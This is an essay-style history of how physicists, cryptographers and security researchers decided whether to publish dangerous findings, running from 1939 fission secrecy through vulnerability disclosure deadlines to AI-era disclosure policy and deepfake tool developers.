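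On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He warned that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, but then asked it to delay printing them. Fermi disliked the delay but accepted the majority's wish.

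Szilard and his friends now proposed a fuller scheme, in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. But Joliot-Curie cabled back that he wanted to publish now, and the Columbia physicists soon told the journal to print their papers too.

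Weart reconstructed the French group's reasons from its papers and from later interviews. Some were sound, but others rested on mistakes.

| The French group's reason | What Weart's history adds |
|---|---|
| Scientists belong to an international fellowship and shouldn't keep secrets | Joliot-Curie held this as a principle, whatever the risk |
| Rivals would publish first | Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it had offered to wait |
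| Being first would help the group raise money for nuclear power | The group expected nuclear power well before nuclear weapons |
| A bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all | This was right about a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, but nobody had seriously considered separating the rare uranium-235, and plutonium was still undiscovered |
| German and Soviet scientists would get hold of private manuscripts, and already understood the importance of chain reactions | The group's next paper still prompted German scientists to write to their government |
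| The main result had already leaked to the American press | A news agency had confused it with a different and harmless result from Washington |

The group did not claim anywhere in this list that only governments would be responsible for a bomb. The French relied much more on the inevitability argument, and they overestimated their competition. Their next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the German government. The French had treated the danger as common knowledge, but their own paper did much to spread that knowledge. Withholding the paper might have delayed this by only a few months, because the discovery of fission itself was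 already public.

### How American physicists came to withhold their results

Szilard tried again in 1940, starting with his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with his calculations that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He suggested to a government committee that young physicists like Anderson receive extra pay for giving up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The committee did almost nothing, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

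Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked. Later that year German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army officials knew purer carbon might work and chose heavy water because they thought it would be cheaper, so the benefit of Fermi's silence is uncertain.

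In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published a paper that finally persuaded the profession to restrict publication. They had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, but did not see the paper's connection to weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would release harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

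Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Lawrence's job and training hadn't changed, but the German army was now defeating France. Breit also offered some protection for authors' claims to priority, which the French had worried about losing. This suggests that circumstances and incentives mattered more than how physicists saw their profession. Fermi is a partial exception because he held to his principles longer than most, but even he gave way when a respected colleague asked.

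The secrecy itself also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

After the war, many of the same scientists argued for openness again. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the former bomb scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept". They also campaigned for political control of the weapon they had built, so they combined a belief in open science with a strong sense of responsibility.

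### Oppenheimer, Hinton and the pull of discovery

Curiosity is a poor explanation for the decision to publish in 1939, since Szilard's scheme would have let everyone continue their experiments. It may better explain why scientists build dangerous things. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known statement of this view in 1954: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

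Oppenheimer made his remark about "technically sweet" work while defending himself at a 1954 Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. One of the complaints against him was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised the government against a crash programme to build it. He stopped opposing it in 1951, after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work. Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, dates another version of the remark to 16 April, when Oppenheimer said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

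Oppenheimer's accusers suspected his politics, so he had good reason to present his change of mind as a matter of physics. His remark also conflicts with what he did in 1949, when he and several colleagues signed a statement warning that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide. They made that moral argument well before the technical success. The remark fits his change of mind in 1951 better, and it suggests that an attractive design can weaken an objection people have already made.

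On the same day in April, Oppenheimer came close to describing himself as a neutral toolmaker. Asked about his part in choosing targets in Japan, he said he had not been in a policymaking position and "would have done anything that I was asked to do" if he thought it technically feasible. This answer shifts responsibility to the government and would help anyone accused of disobedience. Three days later, the physicist Hans Bethe testified that he and his colleagues started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan. This can't have been true of everyone, because dozens of scientists on the project had already signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender.

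Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. They most often mentioned scientific curiosity, and wanted to see whether their calculations were right before joining any debate about using the weapon. Others hoped to save American lives or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This comes close to describing the neutral toolmaker self-image, though Rotblat had left in protest and was writing forty years later.

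Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, has given both curiosity and inevitability as reasons for doing his research. In 2015 the *New Yorker* journalist Raffi Khatchadourian heard the philosopher Nick Bostrom ask Hinton why he did the research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

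Hinton's 2015 answer is more convincing than his 2023 argument. He was still doing the research in 2015, and he gave an answer that reflected badly on him when more respectable ones were available. It also suggests that he clearly saw the danger, or at least a distant version of it, since he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He made the 2023 argument while looking back on a career he partly regretted, and he called it an excuse himself. That argument is also weaker for him than for most researchers, because he kept working on neural networks during years when few others would.

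Retrospective testimony can show which reasons scientists thought their listeners would accept. It can also reveal considerations that nobody wrote down at the time, such as Fermi's estimate of 10%. But people forget, adapt their stories to the audience and often misjudge why they acted. In 1967, Lew Kowarski, a member of the French group, testified to an American patent compensation board that when no cable arrived, "We simply published." Even the record of a hearing can be unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* gives an example in which the stenographer quoted Oppenheimer as saying "you can't make an anomalous rise twice", when the word he used was apparently "omelette".

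Memoirs can't show what Oppenheimer or Hinton would have done if the work had been dull but equally useful to their careers. Experiments can test the effect of curiosity, at least on a small scale, by changing how curious people are and keeping their other incentives the same.

### "Just math" and the fight over encryption

Cryptographers had a better case than hydrogen bomb designers for calling their work "just math". In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, had largely had the subject to itself.

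In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that the institute might break arms-export law by circulating papers on cryptography. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied that it had asked him to write. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented his students' work at a conference that October while they stood beside him. The MIT researchers stopped mailing copies of their paper while lawyers checked the rules, then sent out thousands. In 1978 the government also imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was trying to patent. It withdrew the order after his university protested.

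The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried negotiation. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, the agency objected to few papers, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use. It failed publicly in 1989, when the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman. Xerox agreed, but an outside reviewer had already given a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

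Breit's committee controlled a small field during a war, and its members were physicists whom the papers' authors knew. Cryptographers in the 1980s worked in peacetime and in several countries, and they had to trust an agency with an interest in weak encryption. Both systems were voluntary, so the difference in results probably came more from these conditions than from how the researchers saw their jobs.

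The inevitability argument was also stronger in cryptography. In 1997 the British government revealed that mathematicians at its signals intelligence agency had discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s and kept them secret. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found the same ideas independently within a few years, so secrecy had only delayed public knowledge of them.

In the early 1990s, American law still treated strong encryption software as a munition. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book that contained the code of several encryption programs, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, spent three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

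Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence, arguing that code was speech. The government argued that it could regulate the program's export because code was a device for controlling computers. In 1999 two of three appeal judges sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of its export rules on encryption in 2000.

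In Bernstein v. United States, it was the government that called encryption code a tool. Bernstein's argument concerned whether officials could require a licence to publish the code. It did not settle who was responsible for the code's effects, since a person can have the right to publish something and still be to blame for what it does. The people fighting the export controls were not neutral about encryption either. Zimmermann wrote PGP partly to protect political activists, and the cypherpunk campaigners wanted cryptography to take power away from governments. They promoted encryption for the effects they hoped it would have, and called code mathematics in public arguments because this was a strong defence.

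Many people now think the cryptographers were right to publish. Strong encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages, and in 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the benefits of its wider use outweighed the harm. The export controls caused damage for years, because web servers kept supporting the weak encryption that the old rules allowed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using it. But publication also did harm, since ransomware gangs use public-key encryption to lock their victims' files. The claim that code is just mathematics doesn't help us compare these benefits and harms, because people could say the same of a program that did nothing but damage.

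### Rogaway's case against the politically neutral game

By 2015 cryptographers had won most of these arguments, but Edward Snowden had revealed that governments were collecting private communications on a huge scale anyway. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) accused his colleagues of treating their field as a "fun, deep, and politically neutral game" about imaginary adversaries. Most seemed to feel that Snowden's disclosures had nothing to do with them.

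Rogaway anticipated the reply that mathematical work is relatively apolitical, and answered, "Absolutely not." He distinguished overt politics, such as signing a manifesto, from implicit politics, in which technical work changes who has power over whom. A cryptographer who never votes or protests can still make surveillance easier or harder. On this view, scientists should consider what their work does to society when they choose projects and employers, even though they often can't predict whether others will use it well.

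The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway thought few computer scientists considered their social responsibilities. In nearly twenty years of advising students, he had almost never seen a computer science undergraduate consider an employer's social worth. When he asked candidates for academic jobs about their ethical responsibilities, some didn't understand the question. One, whose research had military funding, told him she felt no social responsibility and described herself as "a body without a soul". Physicists seemed different to him, because the memory of the bomb had given them a tradition of challenging authority. When campus police pepper-sprayed student protesters at his university in 2011, physics was the only department outside the humanities to condemn the chancellor or call for her resignation.

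These are one professor's observations, and job candidates may be unusually careful or clumsy when they answer a question about ethics. Rogaway didn't survey cryptographers or compare the published work of those who thought the field neutral with that of those who didn't. His main complaint was that cryptographers neglected research that would protect ordinary people. If he is right, the self-image affects what researchers study, but it might not affect what they release.

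Some cryptographers have taken his criticism further. Seny Kamara, in a lecture at the field's main conference in 2020, asked whom cryptography serves and urged researchers to work on the needs of marginalised people. But treating cryptography as a game has also had benefits. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a paper on how to play poker fairly without cards, by exchanging messages. To solve that puzzle, they defined what it means for encryption to reveal nothing about a message, and their definition became a foundation of modern cryptography. Researchers who had to justify each project by its social effects might never have started on it. This is a good argument for letting people study puzzles, though someone still has to think about the consequences when the results have practical effects.

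### The cryptography pause of 2026

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased AI models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had been discussing such work with the government since the summer. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results.

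VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied, but two unnamed sources in a Reuters story said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said Anthropic paused in October. The agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't determine whether the government intended these as formal requirements.

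On 5 December the two companies published a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also defended testing models for this ability, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies mentioned this while explaining what they were withholding, though a neutral toolmaker might have used it to disclaim responsibility.

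On 30 November Anthropic had published other AI results, about lattice cryptography, a basis for newer encryption standards. Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use. Anthropic published this attack, which nobody can yet carry out, but withheld findings that could help real attackers sooner. It seems to have judged the danger case by case, although government pressure may also have influenced its decisions.

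Goldwasser, now at MIT, welcomed coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she separated disclosure from research. She argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quoted her in their statement have an interest in continuing their research. Her distinction is useful despite these interests. Szilard made a similar one in 1939, when he asked physicists to delay publishing their papers while they continued their experiments.

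The security expert Christopher Soghoian took a harder line against the NSA, telling Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took nearly the opposite view on a podcast, calling code-breaking research a national security issue and saying the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Altman's position leaves the decision to the state, much as Oppenheimer said he had done at Los Alamos, but it also accepts limits that might set a company back. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

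The record of the 1990s gives more support to Soghoian's prediction that controls will fail than to immediate publication. Diffie, Hellman and Zimmermann were publishing ways to protect messages, whereas the companies in 2026 were withholding ways to break them. Publishing an attack helps defenders only if they have time to respond, and replacing cryptography across the internet is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned, but many other organisations have barely begun. Even a long delay can't protect everything, because if the weaknesses let attackers decrypt messages, anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic could still read it after everyone has switched.

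## How computer security changed its rules for publishing flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. If they tell only the software's maker, attackers are less likely to hear about the flaw, but the maker can take its time over a fix. Telling everyone lets users protect themselves, but attackers can use the same details. Over about thirty years, the usual practice has moved from private reports to immediate publication, and then to coordinated disclosure with a deadline. AI researchers often borrow these rules when they argue about releasing their own work.

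### From vague advisories to Bugtraq

In the early 1990s, many system administrators learned about flaws from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports and worked with vendors. Its advisories were often too vague to help administrators check their systems. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw in full. *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's 2022 report, describes the list as a centre of the full-disclosure movement. Supporters argued that attackers already knew many of these flaws, so secrecy mostly hurt the people defending systems. Opponents thought that publication helped attackers, and that using it to pressure vendors was close to extortion.

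Bugtraq's founder, Chasin, wrote in his welcome message that the mailing list was for recognising and preventing security holes, not for exploiting them, so he did not present it as a neutral tool. In one early dispute, a vendor, rather than a toolmaker, passed responsibility to users. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exploited a weakness in how Microsoft's Windows NT protected passwords. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw and that customers needed to protect their administrator accounts.

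Hackers kept embarrassing Microsoft at conferences and on mailing lists. That July, Microsoft employees met three of the company's most vocal critics over dinner in Las Vegas, and a marketing director told a trade newspaper that hackers "do a service". In 2002 Bill Gates made security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft later hired people from the hacker scene. Goerzen and Coleman rely partly on interviews with hackers who later did well and have reason to see their campaign as decisive. Microsoft's customers also had their own reasons to complain, because two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through its software in 2001.

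After those worms, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, wrote an essay against what he called "information anarchy". He agreed that the people who wrote the worms were criminals, but argued that security researchers had helped them by publishing code that exploited the flaws. His point about shared responsibility was serious, though Microsoft would also have benefited from less publicity.

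CERT/CC had already chosen a middle course in October 2000, when it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller, a security trainer, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Vendors preferred to call private reporting "responsible disclosure", a term that implied anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in 2010.

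### What a finder does under a deadline

When a finder reports a flaw to CERT/CC, CERT/CC forwards the report to the vendor as soon as it can. It includes the finder's name unless the finder objects, and tells the vendor when it plans to publish. After 45 days it normally publishes a note that credits the finder and can include the vendor's side of any disagreement. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if a fix requires changes to a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that many large organisations would struggle to meet a shorter deadline. But if nobody published unfixed flaws responsibly, frustrated finders would publish them on their own to force vendors to act.

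Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, started with a longer deadline. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. From 2021 until November 2026, a Project Zero researcher who found a flaw would:

1. Send the vendor a detailed description and a notice that it had 90 days to release a fix.
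2. Keep the details private and help the vendor develop or check the fix.
3. If the fix came within 90 days, wait another 30 days for users to install it, then publish.
4. If the vendor committed to a fix within 14 days after the deadline, wait for that fix and publish by day 120.
5. If no fix was coming, publish on day 90 anyway.

If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days to fix it. In July 2025 the team also began a trial of telling the public about each report within about a week of making it, without the technical details (Willis, 2025).

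By then the team had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws that counted as new or fixed, and had published 95 of them (4.5%) without a fix. It argued that publishing these flaws gave attackers little help, because turning a report into a working attack took skill and effort, and attackers who could do this could usually find other flaws themselves.

On 13 November 2026, the team dropped the extra 30 days and the grace period. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, and would shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The table shows when the team would publish the details of four flaws under each version of the policy.

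| Vendor releases a fix on | 2021 policy | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, as promised | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

At first, the new policy keeps the details of a flaw private for longer when the vendor fixes it quickly. The old 30-day wait had lost much of its value because attackers can use AI models to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

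Vendors warned Project Zero against shortening its deadline suddenly. They expected that attackers would get hold of unfixed flaws, that staff would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. The team therefore chose to shorten the deadline gradually.

### Whether publication speeds up fixes

Project Zero's record doesn't show that deadlines cause fixes, since vendors might have fixed many of the flaws anyway. The economists and information-systems researchers Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tried to measure the effect of publication itself in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq.

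Arora's team estimated how likely a vendor was to release a fix, or patch, at each moment if it had not yet done so, and how publishing the flaw changed that likelihood. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Medical studies can use it to include patients who are still alive when the study ends, and Arora's team could likewise include flaws that vendors had not yet fixed.

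Publication made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports a similar effect, with the chance of a patch at any given moment rising nearly two and a half times. If a vendor had a constant 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, the patch would take 50 days on average. Raising that daily chance by 137%, to about 4.7%, would cut the average to 21 days.

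Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors, and vendors dealt with severe flaws sooner. They were also faster with flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had good contacts and provided useful analysis. Pressure may therefore work better when someone the vendor trusts is also helping.

Flaws weren't chosen at random for publication, so it is hard to isolate how publication affects the speed of patches. A finder may publish because a vendor is slow, or wait until a patch is almost ready. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and disputed the popular belief that publication speeds up patches. But a simple plot can also mislead. If finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, patches will seem to come faster after private reporting even if publication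 speeds them up.

Publishing a flaw also informs attackers. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that disclosure led to more attacks as well as quicker patches. The net effect depends on how many users install the patch, and how soon. These studies predate most automatic updates and all AI-assisted hacking, so the saving of 29 days is better evidence that vendors respond to pressure than a forecast of how much time disclosure would save in 2027.

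### More flaws and shorter deadlines

A 90-day deadline makes most sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one AI model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

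AI models have also increased the number of flaws researchers report. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. The team often had to contact a vendor several times before both sides agreed on whether a flaw was fixed, and this was becoming unmanageable with so many reports. That is one reason the team's new deadline no longer depends on a fix.

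Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, now have more reports to handle and will soon have less time for each. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not published some serious flaws that are past its 90-day deadline, and is giving those maintainers another 30 days. The extension may be kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors have less reason to hurry if they learn that a deadline isn't firm. Anthropic also tries to help by suggesting a fix where possible and agreeing on a pace before it sends one project many reports.

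OpenAI drew on PHP, a programming language behind many websites, for a five-stage plan to fix flaws that AI finds. The plan lets maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Google Project Zero has generally refused to give affected organisations early warning, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and delay fixes. But if nobody gets early warning, everyone has to install the fix at the same time as attackers start studying it.

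The American government promised an AI-powered clearinghouse for flaws called Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the promises overblown but said it could help organisations decide what to fix first. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Red Hat has to fix many of these flaws, so it has an interest in the pace of disclosure, but it also knows how long fixes take.

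### Why finders changed what they did

One explanation for the move towards coordination is that hackers came to see themselves differently. In the 1990s many of them started to call themselves security researchers and use their real names. One told Goerzen and Coleman that "wisdom was coming right along with the knowledge", meaning that learning to break systems had taught them how vulnerable those systems were. But companies were also starting to hire them, and another interviewee used a real name to get credit and a career in the industry.

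Many supporters of full disclosure published flaws because they already felt responsible for users. Someone with the same sense of responsibility could later prefer to give vendors a deadline before publishing, because vendors had started to answer their email. Explanations for CERT/CC's change of policy in 2000 differed in a similar way. In Government Technology, one observer attributed it to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure, while a CERT/CC employee said it had more to do with the need to publish a wider range of information.

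The best numbers on finders' motives come from *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a 2016 report from a process run by NTIA, an American government agency. Of the 414 security researchers who answered its survey, 92% usually coordinated with the vendor or a third party. But more than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered it. The organisers expected the survey to attract people who already knew about coordinated disclosure, so 92% is probably too high for finders in general.

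Only 15% of respondents expected a bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw, while 70% expected regular updates on what the vendor was doing. This suggests that money was not the main reason most of them coordinated with vendors, although bounties may attract people who would otherwise not look for flaws. Fear of legal action was a bigger obstacle, and 60% said it might stop them from working with a vendor.

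Legal protection has improved since then. In 2022, for example, the American Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But legal threats continue. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% of respondents said they or their employer had faced legal threats. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI would protect researchers who use AI models to look for flaws.

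Project Zero is a clearer comparison, because its researchers changed their rules several times while doing much the same job for the same employer. They gave practical reasons each time, such as slow vendors or faster attackers, and did not mention a new view of their responsibilities. The behaviour of people who find flaws seems to have depended more on whether coordination with vendors worked than on how they saw themselves. Self-image may still affect the earlier choice of whether to report a flaw at all, since someone who doesn't care about users can sell it to a spyware company, and disclosure deadlines don't prevent that.

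### Research ethics and the "hypocrite commits"

Finders can also do harm while looking for flaws. In 2009 network researchers were debating whether they could infiltrate botnets (groups of hijacked computers) to study them. The debate led to the 2012 Menlo Report, which adapted the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (maximising benefits and minimising harm), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. It asks researchers to consider everyone their work might affect, including people who never agreed to take part.

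In 2021 a case at the University of Minnesota showed how easily researchers can overlook such people. A team had submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether its volunteers and professional maintainers would notice. The team called these changes "hypocrite commits" and said it had made sure none of them entered the software. It had not asked for consent, and the university's ethics board had decided this was not human-subjects research. The researchers said they were studying the code review process, not individuals. But people carry out that process, and many were angry that the team had wasted their time and abused their trust. A senior maintainer banned contributions from the university, and the researchers apologised and withdrew a paper that a leading conference had accepted.

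Conferences responded to this and earlier controversies with ethics policies and research ethics committees. USENIX Security, one of the field's top four conferences, made an ethics section mandatory for 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski, 2026) reports that the conference rejected more than 20% of papers in the first submission round, mainly because the section was missing. Many authors did not expect the rule, so the rejections are stronger evidence of missed instructions than of unethical research.

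Hantke's team examined 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom had chaired conference committees. Several interviewees warned that too many rules would encourage authors to comply without thinking, for example by asking a language model to write the ethics section. The team also counted how many papers mentioned ethics, but stopped at 2024 because USENIX authors then had to discuss it whether or not they cared. The study's evidence concerns how researchers view the rules, so we don't know whether the mandatory ethics section has led anyone to withhold or change a release. USENIX Security also expects authors to share their code and data by default, which may lead them to release more.

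At least some security researchers reject the image of themselves as neutral toolmakers. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), an interviewee criticised the idea that "we're computer scientist[s] and therefore we're not guilty of anything". When reviewing papers, this person asks authors to explain how others could misuse their work. None of the study's participants was indifferent to ethics, but people who agree to be interviewed about ethics are unlikely to be indifferent to it.

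### Why the rules may not suit AI

AI researchers sometimes cite computer security as evidence that publishing dangerous knowledge makes people safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that this often holds for software flaws but that researchers can't assume it holds for AI. Publication helps both attackers and defenders. Which side benefits more depends partly on whether attackers would have made the discovery themselves and whether an adequate defence exists.

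Suppose a software flaw causes 10 attacks a month while it is secret and 40 a month once it is public. If the vendor takes six months to fix a secret flaw but only one month to fix a public one, secrecy leads to 60 attacks and publication to 40, so publication is better even though it quadruples the monthly rate. If there is no fix, however, publication adds 30 attacks every month. A method for imitating voices may be closer to the case with no fix, because it exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which no vendor can patch.

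Supporters of openness can reply that some problems with AI resemble software flaws. If a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of a hosted chatbot, its developer can change the system for every user at once. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers accept and coordinate reports of such flaws, much as software vendors do. This approach works less well for models with open weights, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

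Organisations can also defend themselves without a patch. A bank can call customers back before it transfers money, and a website can screen uploaded videos for fakes. Publication may persuade them to do so, as the *FSGAN* team hoped. But thousands of organisations may need to act, and publication sets no deadline for them.

A third reply is that software patches don't work as well as the comparison implies. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a public database had flagged as unsafe, for example because opening the file could run malicious code. They found that 3,757 (22.1%) still appeared in the code of at least one open-source project. This doesn't mean that anyone attacked those projects, and the danger comes from the file itself rather than from a person misusing a model. But it does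 show that developers often don't act on public warnings. Software and AI therefore differ less than they first appear to, which is a reason to be more careful about publishing software flaws rather than less careful about AI.

The ALADDIN team partly followed the security model when it released a detector for its face swaps before giving anyone the weights. The early release gives defenders a head start, but the detector protects only people whose websites and apps use it. No single organisation can announce that a fix for face swapping is ready, as a vendor can for its own software, so a team that waited 90 days would have little reason to think the danger had passed.

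## Interviews with people who build and release AI and security tools

No vendor can patch face swapping, so a lot depends on what the developers of face-swapping tools think they are responsible for. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven members of an open-source deepfake project about the ethics of their work. Some described their job almost exactly as a neutral toolmaker would.

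The project began with an algorithm that an anonymous user posted on Reddit. Its original leader copied the algorithm to the code-sharing site GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it. By the time of the interviews, hundreds of users were often online at once in the project's forums, getting technical help and showing each other their videos. The interviewees included developers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes professionally. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe.

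The deepfake developers Widder and colleagues interviewed were probably more concerned about ethics than most people who make such software, because the researchers chose their project for its public stand on ethics. Its leaders said they intended the software for ethical uses only, and users could be banned from its chat server for even discussing pornography. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, so the leaders were rejecting the most common use of the technology.

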